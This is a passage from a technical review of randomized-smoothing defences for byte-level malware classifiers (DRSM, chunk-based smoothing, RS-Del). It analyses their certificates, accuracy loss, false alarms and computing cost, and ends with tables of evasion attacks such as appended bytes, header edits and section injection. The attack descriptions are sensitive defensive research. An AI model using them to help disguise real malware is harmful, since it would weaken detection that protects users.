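where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. In their example, p is about 0.78 and R about 0.23. They conclude that the verdict can't change if the edited file's features lie less than R from the original's in straight-line distance.

The procedure doesn't support that conclusion. The formula comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's work on images, and their proof requires noise on every input value in every copy. Here, a feature has its original value in about 72 per cent of the copies, because 80 per cent of the features are kept and 90 per cent of those receive no noise.

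The following counterexample is not from the paper. Suppose one feature has the value 1, and the base classifier votes benign if the feature is above 1.0005 and malware otherwise. A decision tree can make this kind of split. About 96 per cent of the copies vote malware, including those in which the feature is zero. With 48 of 50 votes for malware, the formula gives a radius of more than 0.2. But if the attacker raises the feature by 0.001, to 1.001, the 72 per cent of copies that keep its exact value switch to benign, and the verdict changes.

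The votes do support a weaker claim, though not one about edited files. If p is above one half, the winning class probably has a majority among all possible copies of this feature list, not just among the sampled ones.

Adding noise to every feature would repair the proof, but the certificate would still not cover edits to the file's bytes, because Giri and colleagues don't bound how far a given number of byte edits can move the features. EMBER's features include the file's size in bytes, so appending one byte changes that feature by 1. With 50 votes and σ = 0.3, the certified radius can't exceed about 0.3. Giri and colleagues describe no rescaling of the features, and without rescaling, even one appended byte would put the file outside the certified region.

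In an appendix, Giri and colleagues describe the verdict as guaranteed within the radius whatever transformations the metamorphic engine PyMetaEngine performs. A defender could rely on this guarantee only after showing that the rewritten files stay within the radius. Giri and colleagues instead report that most of the files keep a cosine similarity above 99 per cent. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors, not the distance between them. Two vectors of length 1,000 with a similarity of 0.99 are about 141 apart.

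Giri and colleagues also test a version of MalConv with noise added to the eight-number vectors that represent the bytes. Substituting one byte moves the input by the distance between two of these vectors, so the radius could in principle be converted into a number of substituted bytes. They don't do this, and the number would probably be zero. The radius is at most 0.3, so covering even one arbitrary substitution would require all 256 byte vectors to lie within 0.3 of one another.

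## Measuring the loss of clean accuracy

The base classifier in a smoothed detector never receives a whole file, so the detector should make more mistakes than the same network without smoothing. The loss of clean accuracy is the gap between the detector's clean accuracy and that of the undefended model on the same test files. Among published settings that can produce a certificate, the loss ranges from a quarter of a percentage point to 15 points.

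### DRSM

Saha and colleagues retrained the undefended MalConv and the DRSM models in the same way, for ten epochs (passes through the training files), and tested them all on PACE.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Errors per 1,000 test files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended MalConv | 99.73% | 98.61% | 14 |
| DRSM-4 | 99.49% | 98.18% | 18 |
| DRSM-8 | 99.67% | 97.79% | 22 |
| DRSM-12 | 96.07% | 95.88% | 41 |
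| DRSM-16 | 94.29% | 93.30% | 67 |
| DRSM-20 | 91.17% | 91.15% | 89 |
| DRSM-24 | 90.22% | 90.24% | 98 |
| Non-negative MalConv | 88.56% | 88.36% | 116 |

The last row shows an older defence that Fleshman and colleagues proposed in 2018, which doesn't provide certificates. It forbids negative weights in MalConv's final layer, so benign content can't lower a file's score. Even DRSM-24 is more accurate than this older defence, but DRSM-24 makes seven times as many errors as the undefended model.

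Saha and colleagues attribute the decline to smaller windows, which are less likely to contain enough malicious features for a stable prediction. The training accuracies fit this explanation. DRSM-24 misclassifies almost 10 per cent of the files it trained on, so it hasn't memorised them, unlike the networks that Raff and colleagues trained on fragments. Its windows may contain too little evidence to tell the classes apart, although ten epochs might also be too few for the harder task.

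DRSM-4's small loss of accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the detector's first window can hold any program up to about 500 KB. If windows of pure padding don't vote, such a program is classified by a single vote from a network that sees all of it, which amounts to running an undefended MalConv. Because the detector doesn't really smooth these files, it keeps its accuracy on them but can't certify them. With DRSM-24, this is true only of programs below about 85 KB. A slightly longer program gets two votes, and since a tie counts as malware, a benign one is classified correctly only if both votes are benign.

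Clean and certified accuracy seem to come from different samples. Apart from one apparent misprint, every certified accuracy that Saha and colleagues list for the test set is a multiple of 1/541, which suggests a sample of 541 files. The clean accuracies are not multiples of 1/541. Subtracting certified from clean accuracy therefore only roughly estimates how many correct verdicts lack a certificate. With 541 files, a certified accuracy near 50 per cent also has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

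### Chunk-based smoothing

If small windows simply held too little evidence, chunk-based smoothing should do far worse than DRSM. Its 512-byte windows are about 170 times smaller than those of DRSM-24. Yet Gibert and colleagues report much smaller losses on the BODMAS test set:

| Network | Undefended | w = 512 | w = 1,024 | w = 2,048 | w = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 96.96% | 96.06% | 92.90% | 95.64% | 96.23% |
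| MalConvGCT | 96.71% | 95.75% | 96.46% | 96.29% | 93.26% |
| AvastConv | 98.69% | 96.24% | 96.05% | 95.85% | 95.10% |

The base classifier is much less accurate on single windows than these figures suggest, but each file's verdict combines votes from many windows. For MalConv, the certified accuracies imply that 82 per cent of windows are classified correctly. If the mistakes were independent, a 100 KB program with 200 votes would almost never get the wrong verdict. About 4 per cent of files get the wrong verdict, so the mistakes must cluster in particular files.

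A majority vote inevitably concentrates some errors in malware files that are mostly benign. If someone adds 50 KB of malicious code to a legitimate 1 MB installer, only about 100 of its 2,048 windows contain anything malicious, so the vote would label the file benign even if the base classifier labeled every window correctly. An undefended MalConv can flag the same file based on a few blocks because it uses max-pooling.

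The table shows no consistent effect of window size for MalConv or MalConvGCT. Each model has one result about three points below its neighbours. These low results occur at different window sizes, so they look like variation between training runs. Differences of a point or two between settings therefore mean little.

The undefended MalConv may also be a weak baseline. Gibert and colleagues trained one version of MalConv on files with a random 20 per cent of the bytes hidden, and another on files with 3 per cent deleted. These versions beat the undefended model on the same test files, with accuracies of 98.60 and 98.09 per cent. The light random damage probably helped the network to generalise, as training on slightly altered photographs helps an image classifier. Chunk-based MalConv loses between 2.4 and 5.7 points when measured against 98.60 per cent, compared with 0.7 to 4.1 points against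 the undefended model.

### The AvastConv gap

Strangely, chunk-based AvastConv is much less accurate on the validation set, the files set aside for checking a model during development, than on the test set. Across the four window sizes, its accuracy is 86.5 to 87.1 per cent on the validation set and 95.1 to 96.2 per cent on the test set. The undefended AvastConv scores 98.43 and 98.69 per cent on the same two sets. Gibert and colleagues don't explain why the chunk-based model's accuracy differs so much between them.

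The gap probably didn't arise because the model was going out of date. The test set holds the newest files, so an outdated model should do worst there. One failed training run can't explain the gap either, because all four window sizes show the same one.

The other chunk-based detectors also tend to do worse on the validation set than on the test set, by 1.2 to 2.0 points for all four MalConv versions and by 1.6 to 2.2 points for three of the four MalConvGCT versions. For the undefended models the difference is at most one point. The validation period may therefore contain a batch of similar files, perhaps from one malware campaign or one software publisher, that are easy to classify whole but misleading in pieces. A batch of about a tenth of the validation set would be enough. AvastConv might be affected most because its averaging gives less weight to a short telltale sequence.

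This is a guess, and a mistake in the evaluation would also explain the difference. Accuracy by month and by malware family would help to show which explanation is right. Until then, a deployer shouldn't rely on the 96 per cent, since the same detector may have fallen to 87 per cent on files from earlier in the same 14 months.

### RS-Del

Random deletion removes evidence differently, by breaking up the byte patterns of instructions and text. The next table gives the clean accuracies Huang and colleagues report. The last column is the expected number of neighbouring byte pairs that survive intact in one copy of a 1 MB file.

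| Deletion rate | Sleipnir2 | VTFeed | Pairs left intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.9% | 98.9% | All |
| 90% | 97.1% | Not reported | 10,486 |
| 95% | 97.8% | Not reported | 2,621 |
| 97% | 97.4% | 92.1% | 944 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 86.9% | 105 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | Not reported | 26 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | Not reported | 1 |

On Sleipnir2, accuracy shows no trend as the deletion rate rises from 90 to 99 per cent, although the number of intact byte pairs falls a hundredfold. At 99 per cent, a particular four-byte instruction survives whole in only one copy in 100 million, so the base classifier must be using something else. Huang and colleagues suggest that it uses signals that deletion leaves largely unharmed, such as file size or the frequency of each byte value, and signals that are repeated in many places in the file.

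They also argue that, even at 99.9 per cent, the 1,000 copies together give the detector access to almost the whole file, but the copies overlap, so each byte has only a 63 per cent chance of appearing in at least one of them. More importantly, the base classifier votes on each copy separately, so it can't combine information from different copies.

The sharp drop at 99.9 per cent may be partly due to the 500-byte minimum for copies, which Huang and colleagues enforce only in training. At a deletion rate of 99.9 per cent, a file must be about 500 KB long to keep 500 bytes on average. The typical Sleipnir2 file is only about half that length, so the base classifier votes on copies shorter than any it was trained on. At 99.5 per cent, the problem affects only files below about 100 KB.

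Deleting whole machine instructions instead of single bytes slightly improves clean accuracy at the highest deletion rates. With instruction deletion, accuracy is 86.1 per cent at a deletion rate of 99.9 per cent and 96.8 per cent at 99.5 per cent.

Deletion costs far more on VTFeed. At a rate of 99 per cent, RS-Del loses 12 points there and 0.8 points on Sleipnir2. (Huang and colleagues write that the loss on VTFeed is at most 7 per cent, but that is true only of their result at 97 per cent.)

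The origin of the benign files could explain much of the difference. For Sleipnir2, Huang and colleagues took the benign files from a single Windows 7 virtual machine on which they had installed more than 300 software packages, while the malware came from VirusShare. The two classes may differ in simple byte statistics unrelated to malice, which would give a detector a shortcut similar to the "from Microsoft" signal that Raff and colleagues warned about. In VTFeed, both classes come from files that users submitted to VirusTotal over two weeks in 2020, so such shortcuts are probably rarer.

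VTFeed seems the better guide to deployment, but it leaves out the hard cases. It counts a file as malware if at least 40 of 68 antivirus products flagged it and as benign if none did, and it drops the rest. RS-Del's combination of 96.5 per cent accuracy and a median radius of 137 bytes was measured only on Sleipnir2. Given the trend on VTFeed, accuracy on that dataset at 99.5 per cent deletion would probably be below 87 per cent.

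### RS-Del at the wrong deletion rate

RS-Del's clean accuracy looks much better in Gibert and colleagues' comparison, at 98.09 per cent with MalConv, 99.36 per cent with MalConvGCT and 98.65 per cent with AvastConv. But these scores are for the models that delete only 3 per cent of the bytes. Gibert and colleagues say this rate follows the original paper, whereas in that paper Huang and colleagues delete 90 to 99.9 per cent for certification and 97 per cent in their tests against attacks. Deleting 97 per cent leaves 3 per cent, so Gibert and colleagues may have mistaken the share kept for the share deleted.

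With a 3 per cent deletion rate and an ordinary majority vote, the certified radius for mixed edits is zero for every file. A single substituted byte remains in 97 per cent of the copies, so it could overturn even a unanimous vote. RS-Del needs a deletion rate of at least 50 per cent to certify one such edit.

The timings suggest that this is more than a misprint. On a CPU, MalConv took 0.274 seconds per file for 20 copies with bytes deleted and 0.288 seconds for 20 copies with bytes hidden, which keep their full length. At a true deletion rate of 97 per cent, the shortened copies should take much less time. Twenty passes of the undefended MalConv over the whole file would take about 0.264 seconds, so the copies were probably close to full length. Padding the copies back to their original length could also explain the timings at a higher deletion rate, but Gibert and colleagues describe no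 such step.

These results therefore describe a lightly randomized detector with almost no certificate, and they don't measure how much clean accuracy RS-Del loses at a useful radius. The same problem affects every comparison with RS-Del in Gibert and colleagues' paper, including those under attack.

### Why the figures can't be ranked

The experiments differ in too many ways for their clean accuracies to be ranked meaningfully. The reported figures are 98.18 per cent for DRSM-4, 96.5 per cent for RS-Del at 99.5 per cent deletion, and 96.06 per cent for chunk-based MalConv with 512-byte windows.

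| | DRSM | Chunk-based smoothing | RS-Del |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test files | PACE (2022) | BODMAS (2019–2020) | Sleipnir2; VTFeed (2020) |
| Long files | Cut at 2 MB | None above 1 MB | Cut at 2 MB |
| Division into training and test sets | 70:15:15, method not stated | By date | Random |
| False-positive rate | Not reported | Not reported | Set to 0.5% |

A random split makes the task easier, because different versions of the same program can end up in both the training and the test set. Detection is harder when the data is split by date, because the test malware is newer than the training malware. Excluding files above 1 MB ensures that chunk-based smoothing never cuts off the end of a program.

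Another problem is that the public release of BODMAS lacks the benign programs themselves, and Gibert and colleagues don't say how they obtained theirs. They promise to publish the hashes, which would let others look for the same programs elsewhere.

Comparing each detector with its own undefended model removes some of these differences, but not all. RS-Del used the same network, training method and 99 per cent deletion rate on both of its datasets, yet its loss of clean accuracy was 15 times as large on VTFeed as on the other dataset.

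### False alarms

Clean accuracy on a test set that is half malware is also a poor guide to how a detector would work in practice, where nearly all files are benign. Huang and colleagues note that developers usually tune malware detectors to keep the false-positive rate, the share of benign files flagged, below a limit of 0.1 to 1 per cent. They chose a rate of 0.5 per cent, at which the undefended MalConv catches 98.2 per cent of the malware in Sleipnir2 and RS-Del with 99.5 per cent deletion catches 93.2 per cent. Accuracy falls by only 2.4 points, but the share of malware missed almost quadruples, from 1.8 to 6.8 per cent.

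The same arithmetic applies to VTFeed. RS-Del at 99 per cent deletion has an accuracy of 86.9 per cent and a false positive rate of 0.5 per cent, so it must miss about a quarter of the malware. The undefended model misses less than 2 per cent.

For chunk-based smoothing, the false-positive rate has to be estimated. Gibert and colleagues report the detection rate on 500 malicious test files and the area under the ROC curve on the full test set. This area normally summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. Here it is always within 0.16 points of the accuracy, which suggests that they calculated it from final verdicts instead of scores. If so, it is the average of the accuracy on malware and the accuracy on benign files.

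Undefended MalConv has an area of 96.91 per cent and detects 94.2 per cent of the malware, so it must correctly classify about 99.6 per cent of the benign files. With 512-byte windows, the area is 96.06 per cent and the detection rate is 96.8 per cent, so the figure for benign files falls to about 95.3 per cent. Smoothing apparently made this detector better at finding malware and much worse at recognizing benign files. These estimates come from a sample of 500 files and could be off by a percentage point or two.

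Suppose that a company scans 100,000 files, of which 100 are malicious. If each detector performed as it did on its own test set, the results would be roughly these:

| Detector | Clean accuracy | Malware caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended MalConv (Sleipnir2) | 98.9% | 98 | 500 |
| RS-Del, 99.5% deletion (Sleipnir2) | 96.5% | 93 | 500 |
| Undefended MalConv (BODMAS) | 96.96% | 94 | 400 |
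| Chunk-based MalConv, w = 512 (BODMAS) | 96.06% | 97 | 4,700 |

RS-Del and chunk-based MalConv differ by less than half a percentage point in clean accuracy, but the chunk-based detector raises about nine times as many false alarms. About one in 50 of its alarms would be correct, compared with about one in six for RS-Del.

A defender could correct this by requiring a higher score before a window votes for malware. As with RS-Del, the certificates would remain valid if the threshold were fixed in advance. The higher threshold would probably let more benign verdicts and fewer malware verdicts qualify for a certificate. Neither group that uses windows reports testing this, so nobody knows how much malware chunk-based smoothing would miss at a false-positive rate of 0.5 per cent.

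Saha and colleagues don't give separate error rates for malware and benign files. If half of their test files are benign, DRSM-24's false-positive rate could be from zero to 19.5 per cent, and DRSM-4's could be as high as 3.6 per cent.

### When the benign files change

A threshold that gives few false alarms on one collection of files may give many on another. Saha and colleagues trained an undefended MalConv on EMBER, from 2017, and VTFeed, from 2020. It classified 98.91 per cent of the VTFeed test files correctly, so if half of those files were benign, it flagged at most 2.2 per cent of the benign ones. It flagged 12.22 per cent of the benign files in PACE, which date from 2022. At that rate, the example above would produce about 12,200 false alarms.

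Saha and colleagues attribute the increase to the passage of time. They suggest that benign programs change as well as malware, because companies update their software for new versions of Windows. This is plausible, but the benign files in PACE also come from different sources, mostly software download sites rather than VirusTotal. An old program from SourceForge might have caused the same false alarm. Testing the model on older files from the same sites would separate the two causes.

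Retraining solved most of the problem. After training on VTFeed and PACE together, the undefended MalConv reached 98.61 per cent on PACE. But DRSM's clean accuracies therefore come from detectors trained on files from the same collection as the test files. Huang and colleagues also trained and tested on the same collections. In their certification experiments they adjusted the threshold on the test set, which a deployer can't do with files that haven't arrived yet.

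The split by date in BODMAS is the closest anyone came to testing a smoothed detector on newer files. The undefended models did slightly better on the latest files than on the validation set, so there is no sign that they get worse on newer files, but the dataset spans only 14 months. PACE, the most recent of the dated collections, is four years old. Before using any of these detectors, a deployer would have to measure false alarms on current programs from their own network, reset the threshold if necessary, and then recompute the certificates from the new votes.

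## Measuring the added inference cost

Smoothing also adds computing time, because the base classifier has to classify many reduced copies of each file. The added time depends on how many bytes the network reads, how many copies it classifies, and how long the detector takes to prepare them.

### A cost model

A convolutional network's computation is roughly proportional to the number of bytes it reads, so a convenient unit is one file length, the computation the undefended model needs for one pass over the whole file.

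In window voting, the network reads about as many bytes as the file contains, whatever the window size, because the windows don't overlap. But it reads them in many small pieces. For example, a 1 MB file has 2,048 windows of 512 bytes.

Random deletion with N copies costs N × (1 − p_del) file lengths:

| Deletion rate | Copies | File lengths read |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 20 | 19.4 |
| 3% | 100 | 97 |
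| 90% | 1,000 | 100 |
| 97% | 1,000 | 30 |
| 99.5% | 1,000 | 5 |
| 99.5% | 5,000 | 25 |

A higher deletion rate, which raises the ceiling on the certified radius but can lower clean accuracy, also makes the votes cheaper.

Like the undefended MalConv in the same experiments, DRSM always reads its full 2 MB input, so smoothing should add little time. It makes at most 24 calls to the network per file, and it could skip windows that hold only padding. Saha and colleagues report no inference times to check this against. The separate networks also need little memory, since MalConv has about a million parameters and 24 copies take up roughly 100 MB.

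### Paying for a verdict or for a certificate

With window voting, the certificate adds almost no computation because it uses the same votes as the verdict. RS-Del samples 1,000 copies of a file for the verdict and 4,000 more for the certificate, so certifying a file takes five times as much computation as classifying it alone.

A deployer who only wants to flag malware can skip computing the radius, because the vote makes the detector harder to fool either way. The detector can also stop classifying copies once the remaining ones can't change the majority, for example when the first 501 of 1,000 agree.

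The deployer needs certificates once before deployment, to measure certified accuracy on a test set, and afterwards whenever a decision about a file depends on its radius. For example, a program classified as benign might be allowed to run on a sensitive machine only if the detector can rule out that it is malware disguised with up to 100 edits. Certifying only the benign verdicts would save little computation, since nearly all files are benign.

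### CPU times

Gibert and colleagues timed their detectors on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i7-7700K processor, using files of up to 1 MB. The table gives seconds per file, with the multiple of the undefended model's time in brackets. The windows are 512 bytes for MalConv, 2,048 for MalConvGCT and 1,024 for AvastConv.

| Network | Undefended | Window voting | Random deletion, 20 copies | Random deletion, 100 copies |
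|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 0.0132 | 0.0543 (4.1×) | 0.2736 (20.7×) | 1.4236 (108×) |
| MalConvGCT | 0.0579 | 0.5537 (9.6×) | 1.3270 (22.9×) | 7.3082 (126×) |
| AvastConv | 0.0542 | 0.6734 (12.4×) | 1.2751 (23.5×) | 5.4106 (100×) |

The random-deletion models delete only 3 per cent of the bytes, so they have almost no certificate. Their inference times are close to the cost model's predictions of 19.4 times the undefended model's time for 20 copies and 97 times for 100 copies.

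Window voting takes much longer than a single pass over the whole file, even though its windows add up to only one file length. This is probably because a network does some work once per input, however short the input is. AvastConv ends in three fully connected layers, which run once on a whole 1 MB file but 1,024 times when the file is cut into windows of 1,024 bytes. MalConv has a lighter final stage, and its ratio is the lowest of the three networks even though it has the smallest windows.

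Window voting is therefore five times as fast as random deletion with 20 copies for MalConv, but only about twice as fast for AvastConv. At a 99.5 per cent deletion rate, random deletion could be nearly as fast as window voting for MalConv. With 1,000 copies, the network would read a total of five file lengths per verdict, which would take 0.066 seconds at MalConv's speed, compared with 0.0543 seconds for window voting. That estimate leaves out the overhead of processing 1,000 small inputs and the time needed to make the copies.

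### Why the GPU changes the order

The same comparison on a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti gives different rankings:

| Network | Undefended | Window voting | Random deletion, 20 copies | Random deletion, 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 0.0213 | 0.0241 (1.1×) | 0.0275 (1.3×) | 0.1473 (6.9×) |
| MalConvGCT | 0.0093 | 0.0414 (4.5×) | 0.0408 (4.4×) | 0.3247 (35×) |
| AvastConv | 0.0122 | 0.0220 (1.8×) | 0.0299 (2.5×) | 0.2205 (18×) |

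The undefended MalConv is the fastest of the three networks on the CPU but the slowest on the GPU, and it takes longer on the GPU than on the CPU. The amount of calculation can't explain this, but fixed overhead probably can, such as the time taken to move the file to the GPU and start each operation, or perhaps a one-time start-up delay that fell within MalConv's measurement.

A GPU does thousands of calculations at once, and a single file leaves much of it idle. Twenty copies processed together can use that idle capacity, so they take far less time than 20 separate passes. With MalConvGCT, they take slightly less time than window voting. Going from 20 to 100 copies uses up the spare capacity and multiplies the time by 5.4 to 8.

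Random deletion takes a quarter of a second on a CPU, or 0.03 seconds on a GPU, which seems tolerable when somebody opens one program. These figures don't quite support Gibert and colleagues' conclusion that its inference time makes real-time detection unfeasible. Their objection is much stronger for a detector that uses enough copies to certify anything useful.

### Making the copies

Huang and colleagues separately timed the two steps of an RS-Del prediction, deleting bytes on the CPU and running MalConv on the GPU. They used 1,000 copies of a 1 MB file on a desktop computer with an AMD Ryzen 7 5800X processor and an RTX 3090 GPU.

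| Method | Making the copies | Running the network |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting 90% | 10.42 s | 0.070 s |
| Deleting 99% | 8.79 s | 0.043 s |
| Hiding 90% | 15.29 s | 0.352 s |
| Hiding 99% | 15.60 s | 0.352 s |

The network accounts for less than 1 per cent of RS-Del's running time, so an estimate based only on the bytes the network reads leaves out nearly all of the total, though it works well for the network's own time. The two deletion results imply that the network takes a fixed 0.040 seconds plus 0.0003 seconds for each file length of bytes it reads. By that estimate, 1,000 full-length copies should take 0.34 seconds, and the measured time for hiding, which keeps the full length, was 0.352 seconds. At a deletion rate of 99 per cent, the fixed time is already most of the network's time, so deleting more bytes would hardly make the network faster.

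Deletion is slow because it requires a random decision about every byte in each copy, or a billion decisions for 1,000 copies of a 1 MB file. Huang and colleagues describe their code as unoptimized and expect it to run faster in parallel or on the GPU.

The detector could also make each copy with fewer random draws by drawing the distance to the next surviving byte from a geometric distribution, instead of deciding separately whether to delete each byte. RS-Del doesn't mention this method. The copies have exactly the same probabilities, so the certificate stays valid. At a deletion rate of 99.5 per cent, a 1 MB file would need about 5,200 random draws per copy instead of a million. Nobody appears to have timed RS-Del this way, so its published times are probably far from the best possible.

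Certifying whole test sets took days. On the 13,904 test files in Sleipnir2, RS-Del took 65 hours at a deletion rate of 95 per cent, or about 17 seconds per file, while the undefended model took five minutes. Deleting machine instructions instead of bytes took 140 hours, and hiding bytes took 210. On the 27,832 files in VTFeed, RS-Del took 500 hours at a rate of 97 per cent, or about 65 seconds per file, while the undefended model took four minutes.

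### What fewer copies do to the radius

Gibert and colleagues cut the number of copies from 100 to 20 because the area under the ROC curve changed by no more than 0.11 points. That is reasonable for their verdicts, since each copy keeps 97 per cent of the bytes and a few nearly identical copies represent the rest well. At a deletion rate of 99.5 per cent, the copies have few bytes in common, so small samples may be less reliable.

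A certificate depends on the sample size even when the vote is unanimous, because the lower confidence bound falls as the sample shrinks. The next table applies RS-Del's radius formulas at a deletion rate of 99.5 per cent, with α = 0.05. The last column gives the number of inserted bytes that a unanimous benign vote rules out for a received file.

| Copies used to certify | Any edits, unanimous vote | Any edits, 5% of votes opposed | Insertions ruled out, unanimous vote |
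|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 89 | 66 | 255 |
| 100 | 126 | 101 | 564 |
| 1,000 | 137 | 114 | 1,021 |
| 4,000 | 137 | 117 | 1,297 |

Four copies or fewer can't certify anything, because even a unanimous vote leaves the lower bound below one half. With 20 copies, the certificate reaches almost two thirds of the 138-byte ceiling, and with 100 copies it reaches more than 90 per cent.

For mixed edits, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 4,000 copies extends the certified radius by only zero to three bytes in these examples. A defender could therefore certify with 1,000 new copies and reduce the total from 25 file lengths to 10. For inserted bytes, each doubling of a unanimous sample extends the radius by about 138 bytes, so the larger sample is worth considering if the main concern is malware with added content.

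### Training

With 512-byte windows, each training pass of chunk-based smoothing processes only 1/2,048 of a 1 MB program. By comparison, Gibert and colleagues point out that Raff and colleagues spread the training of the original MalConv over the eight GPUs of a DGX-1 server. Gibert and colleagues give no training times, however, and a network trained on one window per pass may need more passes.

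DRSM trains up to 24 networks, but each reads only its own part of the file, so together they read about as much per pass as one undefended MalConv. Saha and colleagues mostly used four RTX A4000 and two RTX A5000 GPUs.

RS-Del's effect on training time is harder to summarise because it varied by dataset. On Sleipnir2, Huang and colleagues trained the undefended model for 50 epochs in 22 hours and RS-Del, at a deletion rate of 95 per cent, for 100 epochs in 39 hours, so an epoch took about the same time. But the undefended model converged after 15 epochs and RS-Del after 50. If both had stopped there, RS-Del would have taken about three times as long. On VTFeed, 100 epochs took 139 hours without smoothing and 152 hours with it, but RS-Del converged slightly sooner, after 20 epochs compared with 25 for the undefended model.

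Deleting bytes makes the copies shorter, but shorter copies don't always speed up training. On the desktop computer, an epoch took about five times as long with hidden bytes as with deleted ones. On the cluster, 100 epochs took 40 hours with hidden bytes and 39 hours with deleted ones. Something other than the neural network's computation, perhaps loading files or preparing the copies, probably limited training speed there.

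### A million files a day

Suppose a company's mail scanner receives a million programs a day, or 11.6 per second. Assume they arrive evenly, each computer handles one file at a time around the clock, and loading a file takes no time. The first four rows use the CPU times for MalConv and assume files like those Gibert and colleagues timed.

The last two rows are based on RS-Del's 65-hour run on Sleipnir2, so they apply to similar files and to computers with 12 processor cores and a P100 GPU. They are also based on the assumption that the time is proportional to the number of copies, so that the verdict takes a fifth of the total.

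| Detector | Seconds per file | Computers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended MalConv | 0.0132 | 1 (busy 15% of the time) |
| Window voting, certificate included | 0.0543 | 1 (busy 63% of the time) |
| Random deletion at 3%, 20 copies | 0.2736 | 4 |
| Random deletion at 3%, 100 copies | 1.4236 | 17 |
| RS-Del at 95%, verdict only | 3.4 | 39 |
| RS-Del at 95%, verdict and certificate | 16.8 | 195 |

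Window voting can still run on one computer, but real traffic comes in bursts, so a careful operator would buy a second. RS-Del needs 195 computers as much because its code is slow as because of the method itself, and faster deletion could greatly reduce that number.

The company could also certify only the 1 per cent of files bound for its most sensitive machines. Those 10,000 files need 4,000 extra copies each, which adds about 37 hours of computing a day at the same speed. In total, 41 computers would be enough instead of 195.

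## Testing smoothed detectors with working attacks

Certificates are conservative by design. Their proofs assume that the attacker wins every vote an edit can affect, which real attackers rarely do because the program still has to run. A detector may therefore withstand edits well beyond its certified limit. Many published attacks exceed that limit, and the only way to learn whether a detector withstands them is to run them.

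Certified accuracy gives a lower bound on robustness, and an attack test gives an upper bound, since somebody may find a better attack. The two are far apart for DRSM-24, which certifies 53.97 per cent of its test files against a block of up to about 80 KB. When Saha and colleagues appended 10 KB to malware it had detected, only 1 per cent evaded it.

Upper bounds of this kind have often been unreliable. Huang and colleagues recall that researchers defeated six of the nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 months before the conference took place, and defeated thirteen other defences soon afterwards.

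### What the attacks change

The last column gives the median edit distance that Huang and colleagues measured on 500 attacked files from Sleipnir2.

| Attack | What it changes | Median edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Append | Adds bytes at the end of the file | Not measured |
| Slack | Overwrites unused padding between sections | 34.7 KB |
| DOS header | Overwrites header bytes that Windows ignores | 58 bytes |
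| Header fields | Alters fields such as section names and the checksum | 17 bytes |
| Header extension | Enlarges the DOS header and fills the new space | Not measured |
| Shift | Adds space between the headers and the first section | Not measured |
| Code caves | Enlarges the gaps between sections and fills them | Not measured |
| Section injection (GAMMA) | Adds content taken from benign programs | 2.10 MB |
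| Code displacement (Disp) | Moves pieces of code elsewhere in the file | 17.2 KB |
| Instruction rewriting (IPR) | Replaces instructions with equivalents in place | Not measured |

Most of these attacks need a way to choose the new bytes. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's parameters and can calculate which changes would lower the malware score. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit altered files and see how the detector responds.

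### DRSM on 200 malicious files

For each model, Saha and colleagues picked 200 malicious files that it classified correctly. The table shows the share of these files that evaded detection after each attack. Section injection is a black-box attack, and the other results are for white-box versions of the attacks.

| Attack | MalConv | DRSM-4 | DRSM-8 | DRSM-12 | DRSM-16 | DRSM-24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
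| Append | 82.5% | 10% | 7% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Slack | 79.5% | 22.5% | 25.5% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Header extension | 98% | 72% | 78% | 12.5% | 2% | 1% |
| Header fields | 26.5% | 10% | 17% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| DOS header, part | 16.5% | 7.5% | 12% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| DOS header, all usable bytes | 49.5% | 41.5% | 41.5% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Code displacement | 89.5% | 42% | 35.5% | 12.5% | 5.5% | 1% |
| Instruction rewriting | 18% | 9.5% | 5% | 2.5% | 1% | 1% |
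| Section injection | 24% | 4% | 1.5% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Header extension did the most damage to the models with four and eight windows. DRSM's certificate doesn't cover this attack.

The DOS header attack overwrites fewer than 64 bytes, all of them in the first window, so it can flip only one vote. It still evaded DRSM-4 and DRSM-8 with 41.5 per cent of the malware, which means a single vote decided the verdict for each of those files. Many of them were probably short programs, which may have only one voting window.

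File length doesn't easily explain the next step, to 12 windows, where the same attack succeeds on only 5 per cent of the files. For length alone to account for that, most of the affected programs would have to be between about 170 and 250 KB long. The models with more windows may be more likely to classify any file as malware. That would make evasion harder and would also lower clean accuracy, which starts to fall noticeably at the same point. Because all the test files are malicious, a detector that flagged everything would get a perfect score. Saha and colleagues don't report false alarms, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement is real.

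The 1 per cent figures are also odd, because section injection and all eight white-box attacks each succeeded against DRSM-24 on exactly two of 200 files. Perhaps they were the same two files, with votes so close that almost any change to the file would change the result. The success rates also leave out malware that a model misses without any attack, and DRSM-24 misclassifies almost 10 per cent of its test files.

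Code displacement and instruction rewriting change bytes all over the file, so Saha and colleagues were surprised that DRSM resisted them. They suggest that the changes are spread across so many windows that each contains too few to alter its vote. Scattered changes are the worst case for the certificate, but scattering seems to have weakened the attack here. However, the budget for code displacement was only 1 per cent of the file's size.

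Non-negative MalConv, the older defence without certificates, did worse than undefended MalConv against some attacks. The three attacks that alter existing header bytes succeeded on about 58 per cent of the malware, compared with 16.5 to 49.5 per cent for MalConv. Non-negative MalConv did better against added content in the white-box tests, where header extension succeeded on 26.5 per cent of the files.

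### Why eight windows sometimes did worse than four

DRSM-8 was easier to evade than DRSM-4 in four of the white-box tests: slack, header extension, header fields and the partial DOS header attack. Saha and colleagues suggest that the altered header positions happen to cover more windows in DRSM-8. This seems unlikely for edits that don't change the file's length, because headers usually take up only the first few kilobytes. The first window of either model is much larger than that, so it should contain all the altered header bytes.

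Chance may be enough to explain the differences, which range from 6 to 14 files out of 200. DRSM-4 and DRSM-8 also use separately trained networks. DRSM-8 did better than DRSM-4 against appended bytes and both attacks that rewrite code.

### Chunk-based smoothing on 500 malicious files

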